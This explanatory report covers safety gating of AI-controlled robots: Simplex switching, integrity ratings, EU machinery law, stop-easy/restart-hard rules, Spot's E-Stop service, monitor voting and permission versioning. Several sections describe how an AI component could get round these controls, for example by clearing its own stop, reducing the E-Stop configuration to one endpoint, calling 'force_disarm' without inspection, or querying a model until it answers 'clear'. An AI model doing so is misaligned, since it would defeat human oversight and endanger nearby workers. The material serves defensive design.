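Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (2001) lets a machine use an unverified controller. As Qin and colleagues summarize it, Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one and switches between them based on a monitored condition. In a robot, the AI policy would be the high-performance controller, and a simple, verified controller would take over while it could still keep the robot safe.

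Suppose the warehouse robot is driving toward a barrier, and its simple controller can only brake. Let $x$ be the distance to the barrier, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking deceleration. Leaving out sensing delay and safety margin, the simple controller can prevent a collision from any state in which

$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

These states form its recovery region. The switch can't wait until the robot reaches the edge of the region, because it checks the state only at intervals. If the interval is $T$ and the drives can accelerate the robot by at most $u$, the AI policy might accelerate for the whole interval. The switch may therefore leave the policy in control only if the robot would still be in the recovery region afterward:

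$$x - vT - \frac{1}{2}uT^2 \ge \frac{(v+uT)^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving toward a barrier at 1.2 m/s, with braking at 1.5 m/s², a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and checks every 0.1 seconds, needs about 0.69 meters to accelerate for one more interval and then stop. At 0.60 meters, it can still stop if it brakes at once, which takes 0.48 meters. But if the policy kept control for one more interval and accelerated, the robot would be 0.475 meters from the barrier and need about 0.56 meters to stop. The switch therefore has to act at 0.60 meters, because the next check could be too late.

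The engineers have to prove different things about each part:

- For the simple controller, they must prove that it keeps the robot safe from every state in the recovery region, including with the heaviest load and on the most slippery floor it will meet. They must also show that the code matches the mathematics. This is feasible because the controller is short and its code stays the same.
- For the switch, they must prove that it acts before the robot can leave the recovery region, given the largest error in its sensors and the longest delay between checks.
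- For the AI policy, they need no proof that its decisions are good. They do need to show that it cannot overwrite the switch's memory, use up its computing time or reach the drives by another route. The limit $u$ must come from the drives themselves, since the policy's own behavior guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is only as broad as the recovery region, so in this example it covers only collisions with a barrier. Simplex also requires a simple controller that is known to work. Braking is enough for many wheeled bases, but a two-legged robot can't just lock its joints in midstride, and a controller that keeps it balanced is much harder to verify. A system that returns control to the policy after a takeover needs separate rules for when this is allowed.

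### When the code does less than the design

A design can include a gate that meets every condition while the released software lacks it. Qin and colleagues compared their own released code with its design and published the differences. In the design, the runtime (the software that runs the robot's skills) enforces a time limit on each skill, handles errors, and can retry, switch to another skill or abort safely. The released code does none of this. It calls the skill directly and only screens actions during execution. It also lacks the planned check that one skill's output suits the next skill's input, and its log omits the robot's state.

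The part of the layer that did run stopped the robot too often. It replaced the policy's entire action with zeros whenever the monitored arm came within 8 centimeters of a forbidden zone. The zone lay across the middle of the workspace, and the layer intervened on 75% to 100% of steps. Violations fell by 98% to 100% on five of the six simulated tasks, but the robots completed none of the tasks with the layer active. The evaluation counted only violations, so the layer got a nearly perfect score by stopping the robot. A Simplex switch set too cautiously could produce the same result.

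This kind of disclosure is useful because a buyer can't find such gaps from a diagram. A buyer could instead test the conditions directly by sending an excessive speed command along every path to the motors, trying to change a limit from the AI component's account, covering the gate's sensors, and cutting the gate's power. These tests would quickly reveal a missing safeguard, but they can't show that a safeguard will work for years.

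### Safety integrity ratings

Engineers rate the long-term reliability of each safety function, which includes all the components that work together to reduce a risk. For a protective stop, these are the scanner that detects a person, the logic that triggers the stop and the drives that carry it out. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both use the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that could leave the function unable to provide protection.

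| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | PL a | None | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | PL b | SIL 1 | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | PL c | SIL 1 | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | PL d | SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
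| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | PL e | SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | None | SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The IEC figures in the table apply to functions that operate often or continuously. For functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure each time they are needed.

A million hours is about 114 years, so engineers can't get these figures by watching one machine. They calculate them from the failure rates of the parts, the amount of redundancy, and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults come from mistakes in specification or coding. A good hardware failure rate is therefore not enough, and the standards also require disciplined methods for specifying, reviewing and testing software.

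NVIDIA calls its safety processor "SIL 3 capable", which means that a manufacturer could use it in a SIL 3 function. The finished function would still need suitable sensors, drives and software. The claim applies only to the safety processor, not to an AI policy running on the main processors.

### Why learned components are hard to rate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that a learned person detector has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the manufacturer needs a failure-free test long enough that

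$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad t \ge \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the test takes about 3 million hours. A hundred robots running continuously would need nearly three and a half years, and any failure would extend the test. Test conditions would also have to resemble those at the customer's site, because a learned detector's errors depend on what is in front of it. Retraining the detector creates a new component, and the earlier test hours may no longer be evidence for it.

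Redundancy, the usual way to improve a weak part, helps less with AI models than with relays. If two relays each fail independently once in a thousand uses, both fail together once in a million. Two copies of one vision model will make the same error on the same image. Two different models may also both miss a person crouching under a tarpaulin if neither was trained on images of that.

Conventional software has a specification that reviewers can compare with the code. Nobody can write an exact specification of what a person looks like in a camera image, and a retrained network has no readable list of changes. Qin and colleagues evaluated statistical testing as an alternative. Before releasing a new version of a skill, their system compared it with the old one on separate test episodes. This comparison blocked all twelve deliberately degraded versions, though they note that their choice of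 threshold nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. A second check, meant to detect bad versions after release, missed three of twelve. These results are useful for maintaining software, but they are far from the failure rates in the table.

It is easier to rate the gate and leave the AI policy unrated than to rate the policy itself. Two ISO/IEC documents cover both approaches. One, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), describes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

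Part 1 of TS 22440, a planned technical specification, will set requirements for the same three uses, and engineers are to apply it together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, listed under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of how to apply the specification. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA, which sells safety hardware for AI robots, describes TS 22440 as an emerging standard and says it leads work on it. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the rules it is helping to write.

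### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation adds requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must allow data about their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must ensure these data remain available for one year so an authority can check compliance. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety.

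A gate can enforce the limits on movement space by checking coordinates. Limits on the task are harder to enforce, although a fixed list of skills covers part of them. A prompt alone would be poor evidence of compliance, because the regulation prohibits the action itself and a prompt only makes it less likely. The recording rule applies to the safety system's decisions, so it would not by itself require a record of everything the planner considered. The regulation does not define "correct", but it has separate clauses on stopping, so the word probably covers more than a stop button, for example the ability to restore earlier software or tighten a limit.

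The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include hazards that could arise as the machine's behavior evolves in the intended way, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

Stricter assessment rules apply when machine learning performs the safety function. The regulation lists safety components with self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also lists machines with such systems built in, but the listing covers only those systems. The European Parliament's summary describes third-party assessment as compulsory for both. The manufacturer can have an outside body examine a sample design, approve its full quality system or verify an individual unit, but it can't rely on internal checks.

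This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the gate conventional. A company that uses an ordinary laser scanner to detect people may assess it internally if it follows harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but a self-evolving camera system with the same function needs an outside assessor. An AI planner that performs no safety function does not trigger third-party assessment under these two entries, even if its plans are unpredictable.

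The regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. Intertek argues that a model whose parameters stay fixed after it leaves the factory may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, most learned person detectors would need third-party assessment. Several industry associations asked the European Commission to delay the assessment requirement until at least 24 months after it finished guidance on the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement.

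The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment of 8 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left that date and the clauses on self-evolving control unchanged. It moved machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace safety in Europe, this exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. The amendment instead requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation for high-risk AI systems that are safety components or are themselves machinery products. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A separate proposal on digital documents and technical specifications, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), would also amend the regulation and was still under negotiation in late June 2026.

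## Why is stopping made easy and restarting hard?

In the warehouse robot's permission table, the AI component may always stop the robot but may never reset a stop. This follows a general rule that any one party can stop the robot, but the robot may move only while every required party permits it.

A product expresses the rule exactly. Suppose $n$ parties must permit motion, and let $g_i$ equal 1 while party $i$ permits it and 0 when that party objects or sends nothing. The robot may move only while

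$$g_1 \times g_2 \times \cdots \times g_n = 1$$

The robot may move only when the product of all the factors is 1, so any party can stop it by setting its own factor to 0. The AI component can't restore motion alone, because its factor can't make the product 1 while another factor is 0. A latched stop holds its factor at 0 until an authorized person resets it. Even after the product returns to 1, the robot needs a start command before it moves.

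Stopping is made easy and restarting hard because a wrong restart can do far more harm than a needless stop. People are most likely to be within reach of a robot just after it has stopped, when they come to find out what went wrong.

### Stop and start in machine safety rules

Machine safety engineers settled on this rule long before robots ran AI models. An emergency stop standard from ISO (1996) required the stop to override all other functions in every mode, and in its timeline the machine could restart only after a reset.

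The current edition, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), is more detailed. The emergency stop must be available at all times, and a single human action must be enough to trigger it. It must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire. No start command may affect the stopped operations until someone deliberately resets the stop by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

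Pressing the button should be easy because, under one clause, the designer must ensure that a person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider the consequences. A worker who sees the arm closing on a colleague shouldn't have to work out whether the tote will fall. The engineer has to solve that problem in advance, for example by choosing a suitable deceleration or shutdown sequence. Restarting is usually not so urgent, so a person has time to check the area first.

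ISO also doesn't count the button as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician about to reach into the arm needs another safeguard, such as disconnecting and locking the power supply. The button can't replace guards or other safety functions either.

In a warehouse with twenty robots, engineers also have to decide which ones a button stops. ISO calls the area a button covers its span of control. Normally this is the whole machine, but engineers can divide linked machinery into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. They must then make each button's span clear to the people who might press the button.

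The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), turns the same principles into law. A machine's stop control must take priority over its start controls, so if one operator presses "start" while another presses "stop", the machine stops. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

Starting a machine, or restarting it after a stoppage for any reason, requires the "voluntary actuation" of a control meant for that purpose. Releasing an emergency stop is therefore not enough to restart the machine. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes the same rule from IEC 60204-1.

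The regulation also covers interruptions to the power supply or network. The machine must not start unexpectedly when power or the connection returns, and the interruption must not cancel a stop command. If a planner reconnects with a queue of old movement commands, the robot must not surprise the people around it by executing them.

As an exception, machines in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A warehouse robot that pauses for a worker crossing the aisle could drive on once its safety scanner shows that the aisle is clear. The exception would be hard to justify if the worker could be standing behind a rack, out of the scanner's view. The evidence that the aisle is clear comes from the safety controller's own sensor, so the robot still doesn't restart on the AI component's output alone.

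Engineers can also configure restart behavior in the safety controller. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells them to give the emergency stop priority over all other commands and to process it in every controller cycle. But they can choose between an automatic restart and a restart inhibit for when someone releases the button. If they choose automatic restart, another part of the control system must require a separate start command. An inspector who tests only whether the button stops the robot would miss a mistake in the restart setting.

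The European Union has separate rules for how mobile robots travel. The section that contains the stop-priority and emergency stop rules does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, so it would cover the warehouse robot's arm but not the driving of its base. Instead, a machine driven by remote control must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it detects no validation signal within a set time.

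### What a remote supervisor may do

A person watching a robot from another building may miss something that a person beside it would see. The European Union therefore limits what a supervisor can do remotely with autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machinery that has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement.

The supervisor may use the remote system only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor could not use it to steer the arm through a difficult grasp, for example. The system may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The machine's control system must also keep performing its safety functions itself. If the supervisor orders a start while a person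 is in front of the robot, the robot itself must still detect that person.

Read literally, the visibility condition applies to stopping as well as starting. A failed camera would then disable the remote stop when the supervisor most needed it, which seems to conflict with the rule that nothing may impede stopping. One solution is for the robot to stop by itself whenever the supervisor loses the view. The regulation gives this some support, because it does not let the machine operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

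### Spot's E-Stop service, step by step

Spot's E-Stop service is a software version of the asymmetric rule. It permits motor power only while registered programs, which Boston Dynamics calls endpoints, keep checking in. One endpoint might run on an operator's tablet and another on a computer that monitors the robot's surroundings.

1. **Configuration.** A client tells the robot exactly how many endpoints to expect and gives each one a role and a timeout.
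2. **Registration.** Each program registers for one of the roles.
3. **Check-in.** The robot sends the endpoint a number, called a challenge. The endpoint must return the number's one's complement, which means flipping every binary digit. The correct response to 00001011 would be 11110100, although the real numbers are 64 digits long. The robot then sends a new challenge for the next check-in. A wrong response does not restart the endpoint's timer.
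4. **Stop level.** With every check-in, the endpoint also sends one of three stop levels.

| Stop level | Effect |
|---|---|
| CUT | The robot cuts motor power immediately |
| SETTLE_THEN_CUT | The robot tries to stop and sit down, then cuts motor power |
| NONE | This endpoint permits motor power |

The robot permits motor power only if the configuration is valid, every endpoint in it has registered and checked in with NONE, and no endpoint has exceeded its timeout. When endpoints send different levels, the most restrictive one applies, according to a protocol file from Boston Dynamics (2022). In an example from DroneDeploy, the configuration requires both the company's own software agent and a second program. If the agent sends NONE and the second program sends CUT, the motors lose power.

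An endpoint that stops checking in has a similar effect, in two stages. When its timeout expires, the robot tries to reach a safe state, which may mean sitting down, before it cuts power. It does this because a sudden loss of power makes the robot drop, as Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns. A second deadline, by default typically 3 to 4 seconds after the first, cuts power whatever the robot is doing. If the timeout is 5 seconds and the monitor crashes, the robot would begin to settle after 5 seconds and lose power after 8 or 9 at the latest.

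After every endpoint has sent NONE, a client must still send one command to power on the motors, which may take a few seconds, and then another to make Spot stand or walk. Boston Dynamics encourages clients to keep resending short-lived movement commands, so that the robot stops if the client fails. Spot therefore moves only while it continues to receive both permissions and commands.

The service's challenge is easy to answer, so a correct response from an AI endpoint shows only that a program is running and connected. If a monitor's camera freezes while another part of the program keeps answering challenges, the robot will keep receiving permission. An engineer can prevent this by allowing a check-in only after the monitor has processed a fresh image.

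An endpoint can also withdraw its own stop. The client library in Boston Dynamics' *Estop* has one function that cuts power and another that permits it again, and the same endpoint can call both. ISO's standard, by contrast, requires an intentional human action to reset an emergency stop. If there are several endpoints, an AI program can withdraw only its own stop, and any stop from another endpoint stays in force. But if the AI program is the only endpoint and also holds the lease, it could stop the robot, permit power again, turn on the motors and make the robot walk without anyone else's agreement.

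The library has a function that replaces the existing configuration with a single-endpoint one. An AI program with the right to call it could reduce three required permissions to one. The documents differ on what happens if a client tries to change the configuration while the motors are on. The 2022 protocol file includes an error for refusing the change, while *Robot Services* warns that the change abruptly turns the motors off. Either way, the robot doesn't keep walking under the weaker configuration, but it might later restart under it. The AI component should therefore not have the right to change the configuration.

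Finally, operators can leave out the E-Stop service, because software from version 3.3 onward accepts a configuration with no endpoints. Spot has other ways to stop. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* describe a Keepalive service, out of beta since version 4.1.0, which carries out preset actions if a client fails to check in on time. Boston Dynamics has also added a physical emergency stop button to the robot's back, in addition to the quick stops on the tablet and in Orbit, the company's robot management software. Anyone who wants motor power to require a go-ahead from every monitor has to check whether the E-Stop service is in use and which endpoints it requires.

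### Combining three monitors

Suppose three monitors watch the warehouse robot, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no hazard, and their errors are independent.

If any one monitor can stop the robot, the robot misses a hazard only when all three monitors miss it:

$$0.1^3 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

It avoids a false stop only when none of the three raises a false alarm, so the rate of false stops is

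$$1 - 0.99^3 = 0.0297 = 2.97\%$$

If all three must agree before the robot stops, it misses a hazard whenever at least one of them does:

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271 = 27.1\%$$

A majority vote falls between the two.

| What stops the robot | Hazards missed | False stops when there is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
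| All three together | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If all three monitors must signal a hazard before the robot stops, they miss almost three times as many hazards as one monitor would. The same arithmetic applies to restarting. If a single "clear" signal were enough to restart the robot, it would restart in 27.1% of cases where a hazard remained. Requiring all three to signal "clear" reduces this to 0.1%.

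The any-one rule also causes more false stops. At one check per minute, it would produce about 14 false stops in an eight-hour shift of 480 checks, compared with about 5 from a single monitor. At ten checks per second, if each check were independent, the robot would stop needlessly about every 3 seconds. Monitors that check this often need a far lower false alarm rate, or people will soon look for ways to disable them.

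### Why an unreliable alarm can justify a stop but not a restart

An AI component that makes many mistakes can still provide a good enough reason to stop. Suppose a missed hazard costs 99 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs 1 unit and the probability of a hazard is $p$, moving costs $99p$ on average and staying still costs $1-p$. The robot should move only if

$$99p < 1-p, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 0.01$$

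Now suppose the AI component detects 80% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 10% of hazard-free cases. The robot is working normally, and the chance of a hazard is 1%, right at the threshold. In 10,000 such situations, there would be 100 hazards. The AI component would raise an alarm for 80 of them and for 990 of the 9,900 situations without a hazard. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore

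$$\frac{80}{80+990} = 0.075 = 7.5\%$$

The robot should stop at every alarm, even though more than nine in ten would be false. With a 7.5% chance that an alarm is real, the average loss is about 7.4 units if the robot moves and about 0.9 if it stops.

After a stop, the starting point is different, because something triggered it. Suppose the chance of a hazard is now 50%. This is realistic for one of the three monitors in the previous calculation: if 1% of checks involve a hazard, about 48% of its alarms will be genuine. The AI component then examines the scene and outputs "clear". In 1,000 such stops, it would do so in 100 of the 500 cases with a hazard and 450 of the 500 without one. The chance that a hazard is still there is

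$$\frac{100}{100+450} = 0.18 = 18\%$$

The "clear" signal is useful evidence, but the remaining 18% risk is far above the 1% threshold. Restarting has an expected loss of 18 units, compared with about 0.8 for waiting, so the robot should stay stopped.

A "clear" signal from the AI component is too weak to lower the odds of a hazard from even to the threshold of 1 to 99. The component outputs "clear" in 20% of cases with a hazard and 90% of cases without one, so the signal divides the odds by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, but it would have to divide them by 99. To achieve this with the same false alarm rate, the component would have to miss fewer than about 0.9% of hazards instead of 20%.

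The AI component can't reliably cancel its own alarm either. Suppose the chance of a hazard is 7.5% after it raises an alarm, and it later outputs "clear". If the errors in the two outputs are independent, the chance falls to about 1.8%, which is still above the threshold.

Asking the model again does not solve this. Four independent "clear" signals would be enough in the 50% case, since $4.5^4$ is about 410, but four answers from one model about the same image are far from independent. Asking repeatedly is also dangerous if the robot restarts at the first "clear". If a hazard is present and the model has a 20% chance of missing it each time, the chance of at least one wrong "clear" in ten independent attempts is 89%. A safety controller should therefore not let a program keep querying the model until it returns "clear".

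The AI component can still contribute to a restart decision. Suppose an operator also inspects the area and reports it clear in 99% of cases where there is no hazard. From the 50% starting point, the operator's check alone would justify a restart only if the operator missed fewer than 1% of hazards. If the AI component has independently signaled "clear", the operator could miss up to 4.5%, though the operator's check would still supply most of the evidence.

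### What the calculations assume

Both calculations assume that stopping itself is safe. If the robot might fall or drop a heavy load when it stops, that harm has to be added to the other downsides of stopping, and the threshold rises.

The choice between voting rules also depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless stop. Suppose 100 of 10,000 checks involve a hazard, and a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. The total harm is then equivalent to about 304 needless stops under the any-one rule and about 280 under the two-of-three rule, which avoids nearly 300 needless stops. The any-one rule becomes better once a missed hazard is more than about 108 times as bad as a needless stop. When the hazard is a crushed hand and the needless stop lasts a minute, the ratio is probably far higher than that. For a slow, light robot that can only damage cardboard boxes,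 the two-of-three rule might be better.

A stop can also become more disruptive the longer it lasts, as when a robot blocks an aisle for an hour rather than a minute. For the AI component's "clear" to justify a restart at an 18% chance of a hazard, staying stopped would have to be 22 times as bad as in the example. A long queue of totes might reach that figure in a calculation, but sending a person to look is better than accepting an 18% chance of injuring someone.

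The result also depends on the 50% starting point. If the chance of a hazard after a stop were below about 4.3%, a single "clear" from the AI component would bring it under the threshold. The chance could be that low if dust constantly trips a sensor. An engineer would need reliable records of past stops to know this, and fixing the sensor would usually be better.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the monitors make errors independently. Suppose all three share a camera that can't detect a person in dark clothing at the unlit end of an aisle, and such cases make up 2% of hazards. If each monitor still misses 10% of hazards overall, and their remaining errors are independent, the any-one rule misses about 2.05% of hazards instead of 0.1%. A fourth monitor using the same camera could not bring the figure below 2%, but a laser scanner that doesn't depend on the light might detect the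 person.

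## What must be checked before the robot moves again?

Suppose the safety controller stopped the warehouse robot because a worker stepped in front of it, and the worker has now left the aisle. Four things should happen before the robot drives on:

1. The cause of the stop goes away. If the robot moves before then, it may hit the worker.
2. An authorized person or safety function clears the stop. Without this step, the stop ends whenever the sensor's signal returns, as it did in the OSHA accident in which a worker cleaned a reflector and the robot struck him.
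3. The robot updates its picture of the surroundings. The worker may have left a ladder in the aisle, and a robot that relies on its old picture could drive into it.
4. The safety controller issues a new permission to move. If the old permission came back into force instead, the robot could execute a command that the AI component produced before the stop.

The order of the last three steps matters too. Someone could clear the stop and then walk back into the aisle, so the robot needs sensor data collected after the stop is cleared, and the new permission has to be based on that data.

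### Permission version numbers

*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that separates these steps. A language model plans the route, and an action policy can drive the robot along it. A software layer called the runtime decides which activity has authority to move the robot. On the physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, every movement command for the task must also pass a final filter.

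Old commands are a risk in such a system because language models are slow. When the planner makes every navigation decision itself, each decision takes 3 to 19 seconds. By the time the planner's answer arrives, the robot may have stopped and the scene may have changed.

The filter relies on a stop flag and a version number. An obstacle or a timeout in the control loop can set the flag, which then stays set until something explicitly clears it. The version number, $g$, rises whenever the runtime revokes or replaces a permission. Each command $u$ carries the version number under which the AI component issued it, and the filter accepts the command at time $t$ only if

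$$G(t) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{version}(u) = g(t)] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{preconditions}(u, S(t))] = 1$$

Here $G(t)$ is 1 while the operation that sent the command holds the permission to move, and $S(t)$ is the current state of the system. Each bracketed term is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the stop flag is set, or if no command meets all three conditions, the filter sends the robot a stop command. Commands that pass still go through a check against fresh sensor data.

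Applied to the warehouse robot, a stop and restart could proceed like this:

| Event | Current version | Stop flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy drives the robot | 7 | Clear | The filter accepts commands marked 7 |
| A scanner detects a worker, and the runtime revokes the permission | 8 | Set | The robot stops |
| A delayed command marked 7 arrives | 8 | Set | The filter rejects it |
| The worker leaves, and an operator clears the stop | 8 | Clear | The robot stays still because nothing holds a permission |
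| The runtime checks fresh sensor data and issues a new permission | 8 | Clear | The filter accepts new commands marked 8 |
| The delayed command marked 7 arrives again | 8 | Clear | The filter rejects it |

The version number matters most in the last row. The stop flag is clear and the policy has permission to move again, so the filter identifies the old command by its version number. An age limit would be less reliable because a filter that accepted any command less than 2 seconds old would still pass one issued just before a one-second stop.

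A command can have the correct version number even if the AI component used outdated information. For example, the planner could use an image taken before the stop and send its command under version 8. The filter would then depend on the other checks to catch the mistake.

In an opinion article on autonomous weapons for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes a stricter rule that would tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, including the sensor frame and the version of the AI model. If any of this evidence changed before the action, the permission would lapse. A moving robot gets new camera images many times a second, so engineers would have to decide which changes are large enough to cancel the permission.

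### Which parts of NavGPT-3 were tested

Appendix B of *NavGPT-3* describes the full design, but Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the system in a simulator that runs a simpler design. The simulator includes the version checks but executes only one motion operation at a time, and it does not test an independent safety monitor that interrupts the robot. The system's 90.43% success rate on a simulated route-following benchmark, which matches that of human followers, is therefore not evidence that the monitor works.

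Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on the Go2. In the protection trials, a soft obstacle entered a protected area while the robot was moving. In the recovery trials, the researchers triggered a hazard, delayed a model's reply, sent the filter an outdated command and then cleared the hazard. Each configuration had 30 trials of each kind, two for each combination of five routes and three timings.

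The researchers varied whether the planner and the policy took turns or worked at the same time, and whether the runtime handled a hazard at the next regular control step or revoked the permission immediately.

| Configuration | Missed stops | Time within which 95% of halts occurred | Trials with an old command accepted | Successful resumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tools, no policy | 9 of 30 | 2,150 ms | 11 of 30 | 53.3% |
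| Taking turns, next step | 7 of 30 | 1,840 ms | 8 of 30 | 60.0% |
| Taking turns, immediate | 2 of 30 | 420 ms | 3 of 30 | 70.0% |
| Working together, next step | 5 of 30 | 1,310 ms | 6 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Working together, immediate | 0 of 30 | 180 ms | 1 of 30 | 80.0% |

Immediate revocation made a large difference in both arrangements. However, the full system still accepted an old command in one trial, which the rule in the appendix should make impossible. The filter may, for example, have checked the version number just before it changed. With only 30 trials, the true rate of such failures could be as high as about 15%.

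A resumption counted as successful only if the robot had fresh sensor data and a new permission, and then finished the task without an operator's help. A robot that stayed stopped would also have counted as a failure, so the 20% that failed were not necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues listed unauthorized resumption among the things to measure, but their results table has no separate figure for it.

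The design also does not specify who may clear the stop flag. Because operator intervention counted as a failure, software presumably cleared it in the successful trials. That is reasonable when a sensor can confirm that a soft obstacle has gone, but a person would need to reset an emergency stop.

### Pauses and faults in two robot interfaces

Engineers often represent these steps as a state machine, a list of the robot's possible states and the commands that move it between them. CRTK, an interface for research robots that its developers have used mostly with da Vinci surgical arms, has separate states for a pause and a fault. The safety controller in the robot software framework Beam Bots (*BB.Safety.Controller*) instead has a state for a robot that may not have shut down properly.

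| | CRTK: PAUSED | CRTK: FAULT | Beam Bots: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A pause command or some safety violations | A safety violation that cut motor power | A failed attempt to disarm the robot |
| Motor power | On | Off | Possibly still on |
| Way out | An explicit command, such as "resume" | The fault clears, or a program retries | A person checks the hardware, then a program calls "force_disarm" |
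| Next state | ENABLED | DISABLED, or ENABLED if a retry succeeds | Disarmed |

A paused surgical arm still has power and can hold its position, so one command can make it ready to move. After a fault, the power is off. If the robot can detect that the fault has cleared, CRTK puts it in the DISABLED state, and a program must send another command to turn on the power.

Some robots can't detect whether a fault has cleared. CRTK lets a program send such a robot an "enable" command from the FAULT state, which may take it directly to ENABLED. Enabling the robot may be the only way to find out whether the fault remains, but a program can send the command without anyone having investigated the fault. A program can also bypass the "resume" command by disabling a paused robot and enabling it again, so anyone who uses a pause as a safety stop has to block that sequence too.

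To disarm a robot, the Beam Bots controller runs a shutdown function for each registered component, with a default limit of 5 seconds. If any of these functions fails or times out, the robot enters an error state and nobody can arm it until the "force_disarm" function returns it to the disarmed state. A program must then send a separate command to arm it.

According to the Beam Bots documentation, "force_disarm" bypasses safety checks and is meant to be used only after someone has manually checked that the hardware is safe. The function cannot confirm that this was done, so an AI component with access to it could clear the error without any inspection.

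These state machines don't replace the other checks. CRTK can report whether a robot has finished homing, the process that establishes its joint positions, but that report doesn't show whether a person or an instrument is nearby. CRTK's command for setting joint positions directly also ignores the timestamp, so an old command that arrived after "resume" could take effect unless the robot's own controller rejected it for another reason, such as too large a jump in position.

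### Why resuming needs a stricter threshold

Suppose the warehouse robot stops when a person is less than 1.0 meter away and may move whenever the person is farther away than that. If the person stands almost exactly 1.0 meter away, small measurement errors might produce these six readings, in meters:

$$1.03,\ 0.97,\ 1.04,\ 0.98,\ 1.02,\ 0.96$$

A robot that was already moving would stop three times and restart twice, although the person hadn't moved.

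Now suppose the robot still stops below 1.0 meter but may not resume until the distance reaches 1.5 meters. It stops at the second reading and stays stopped. If the person then walks away, readings of 1.2 and 1.4 meters don't change anything, and the robot may resume at 1.5 meters. With $p_k = 1$ meaning that the distance check permits motion at reading $k$, and $d_k$ the distance in meters, the rule is

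$$p_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d_k < 1.0 \\ 1 & \text{if } d_k \ge 1.5 \\ p_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Between 1.0 and 1.5 meters, the result depends on whether the robot was already moving. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

The gap also allows for people changing direction. Someone 1.5 meters away who turns back at 1 m/s takes half a second to reach the 1.0-meter limit if the robot hasn't moved. If the robot resumed at 1.1 meters, the person would reach the limit in a tenth of a second.

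*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework that extends the Simplex architecture, applies the same idea to whole sets of states. Once the verified controller has taken over, it must bring the robot into a smaller, safer set of states before returning control to the unverified one. If it returned control at the edge of the larger set, it might have to take over again almost at once.

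The framework takes control back from the verified controller because that controller is usually slower or less capable. In one experiment, Desai and colleagues had a drone visit four points repeatedly under a standard autopilot controller that optimized for time. The drone sometimes overshot at high speed and followed paths that ran into obstacles, but the controller was usable for most of the mission.

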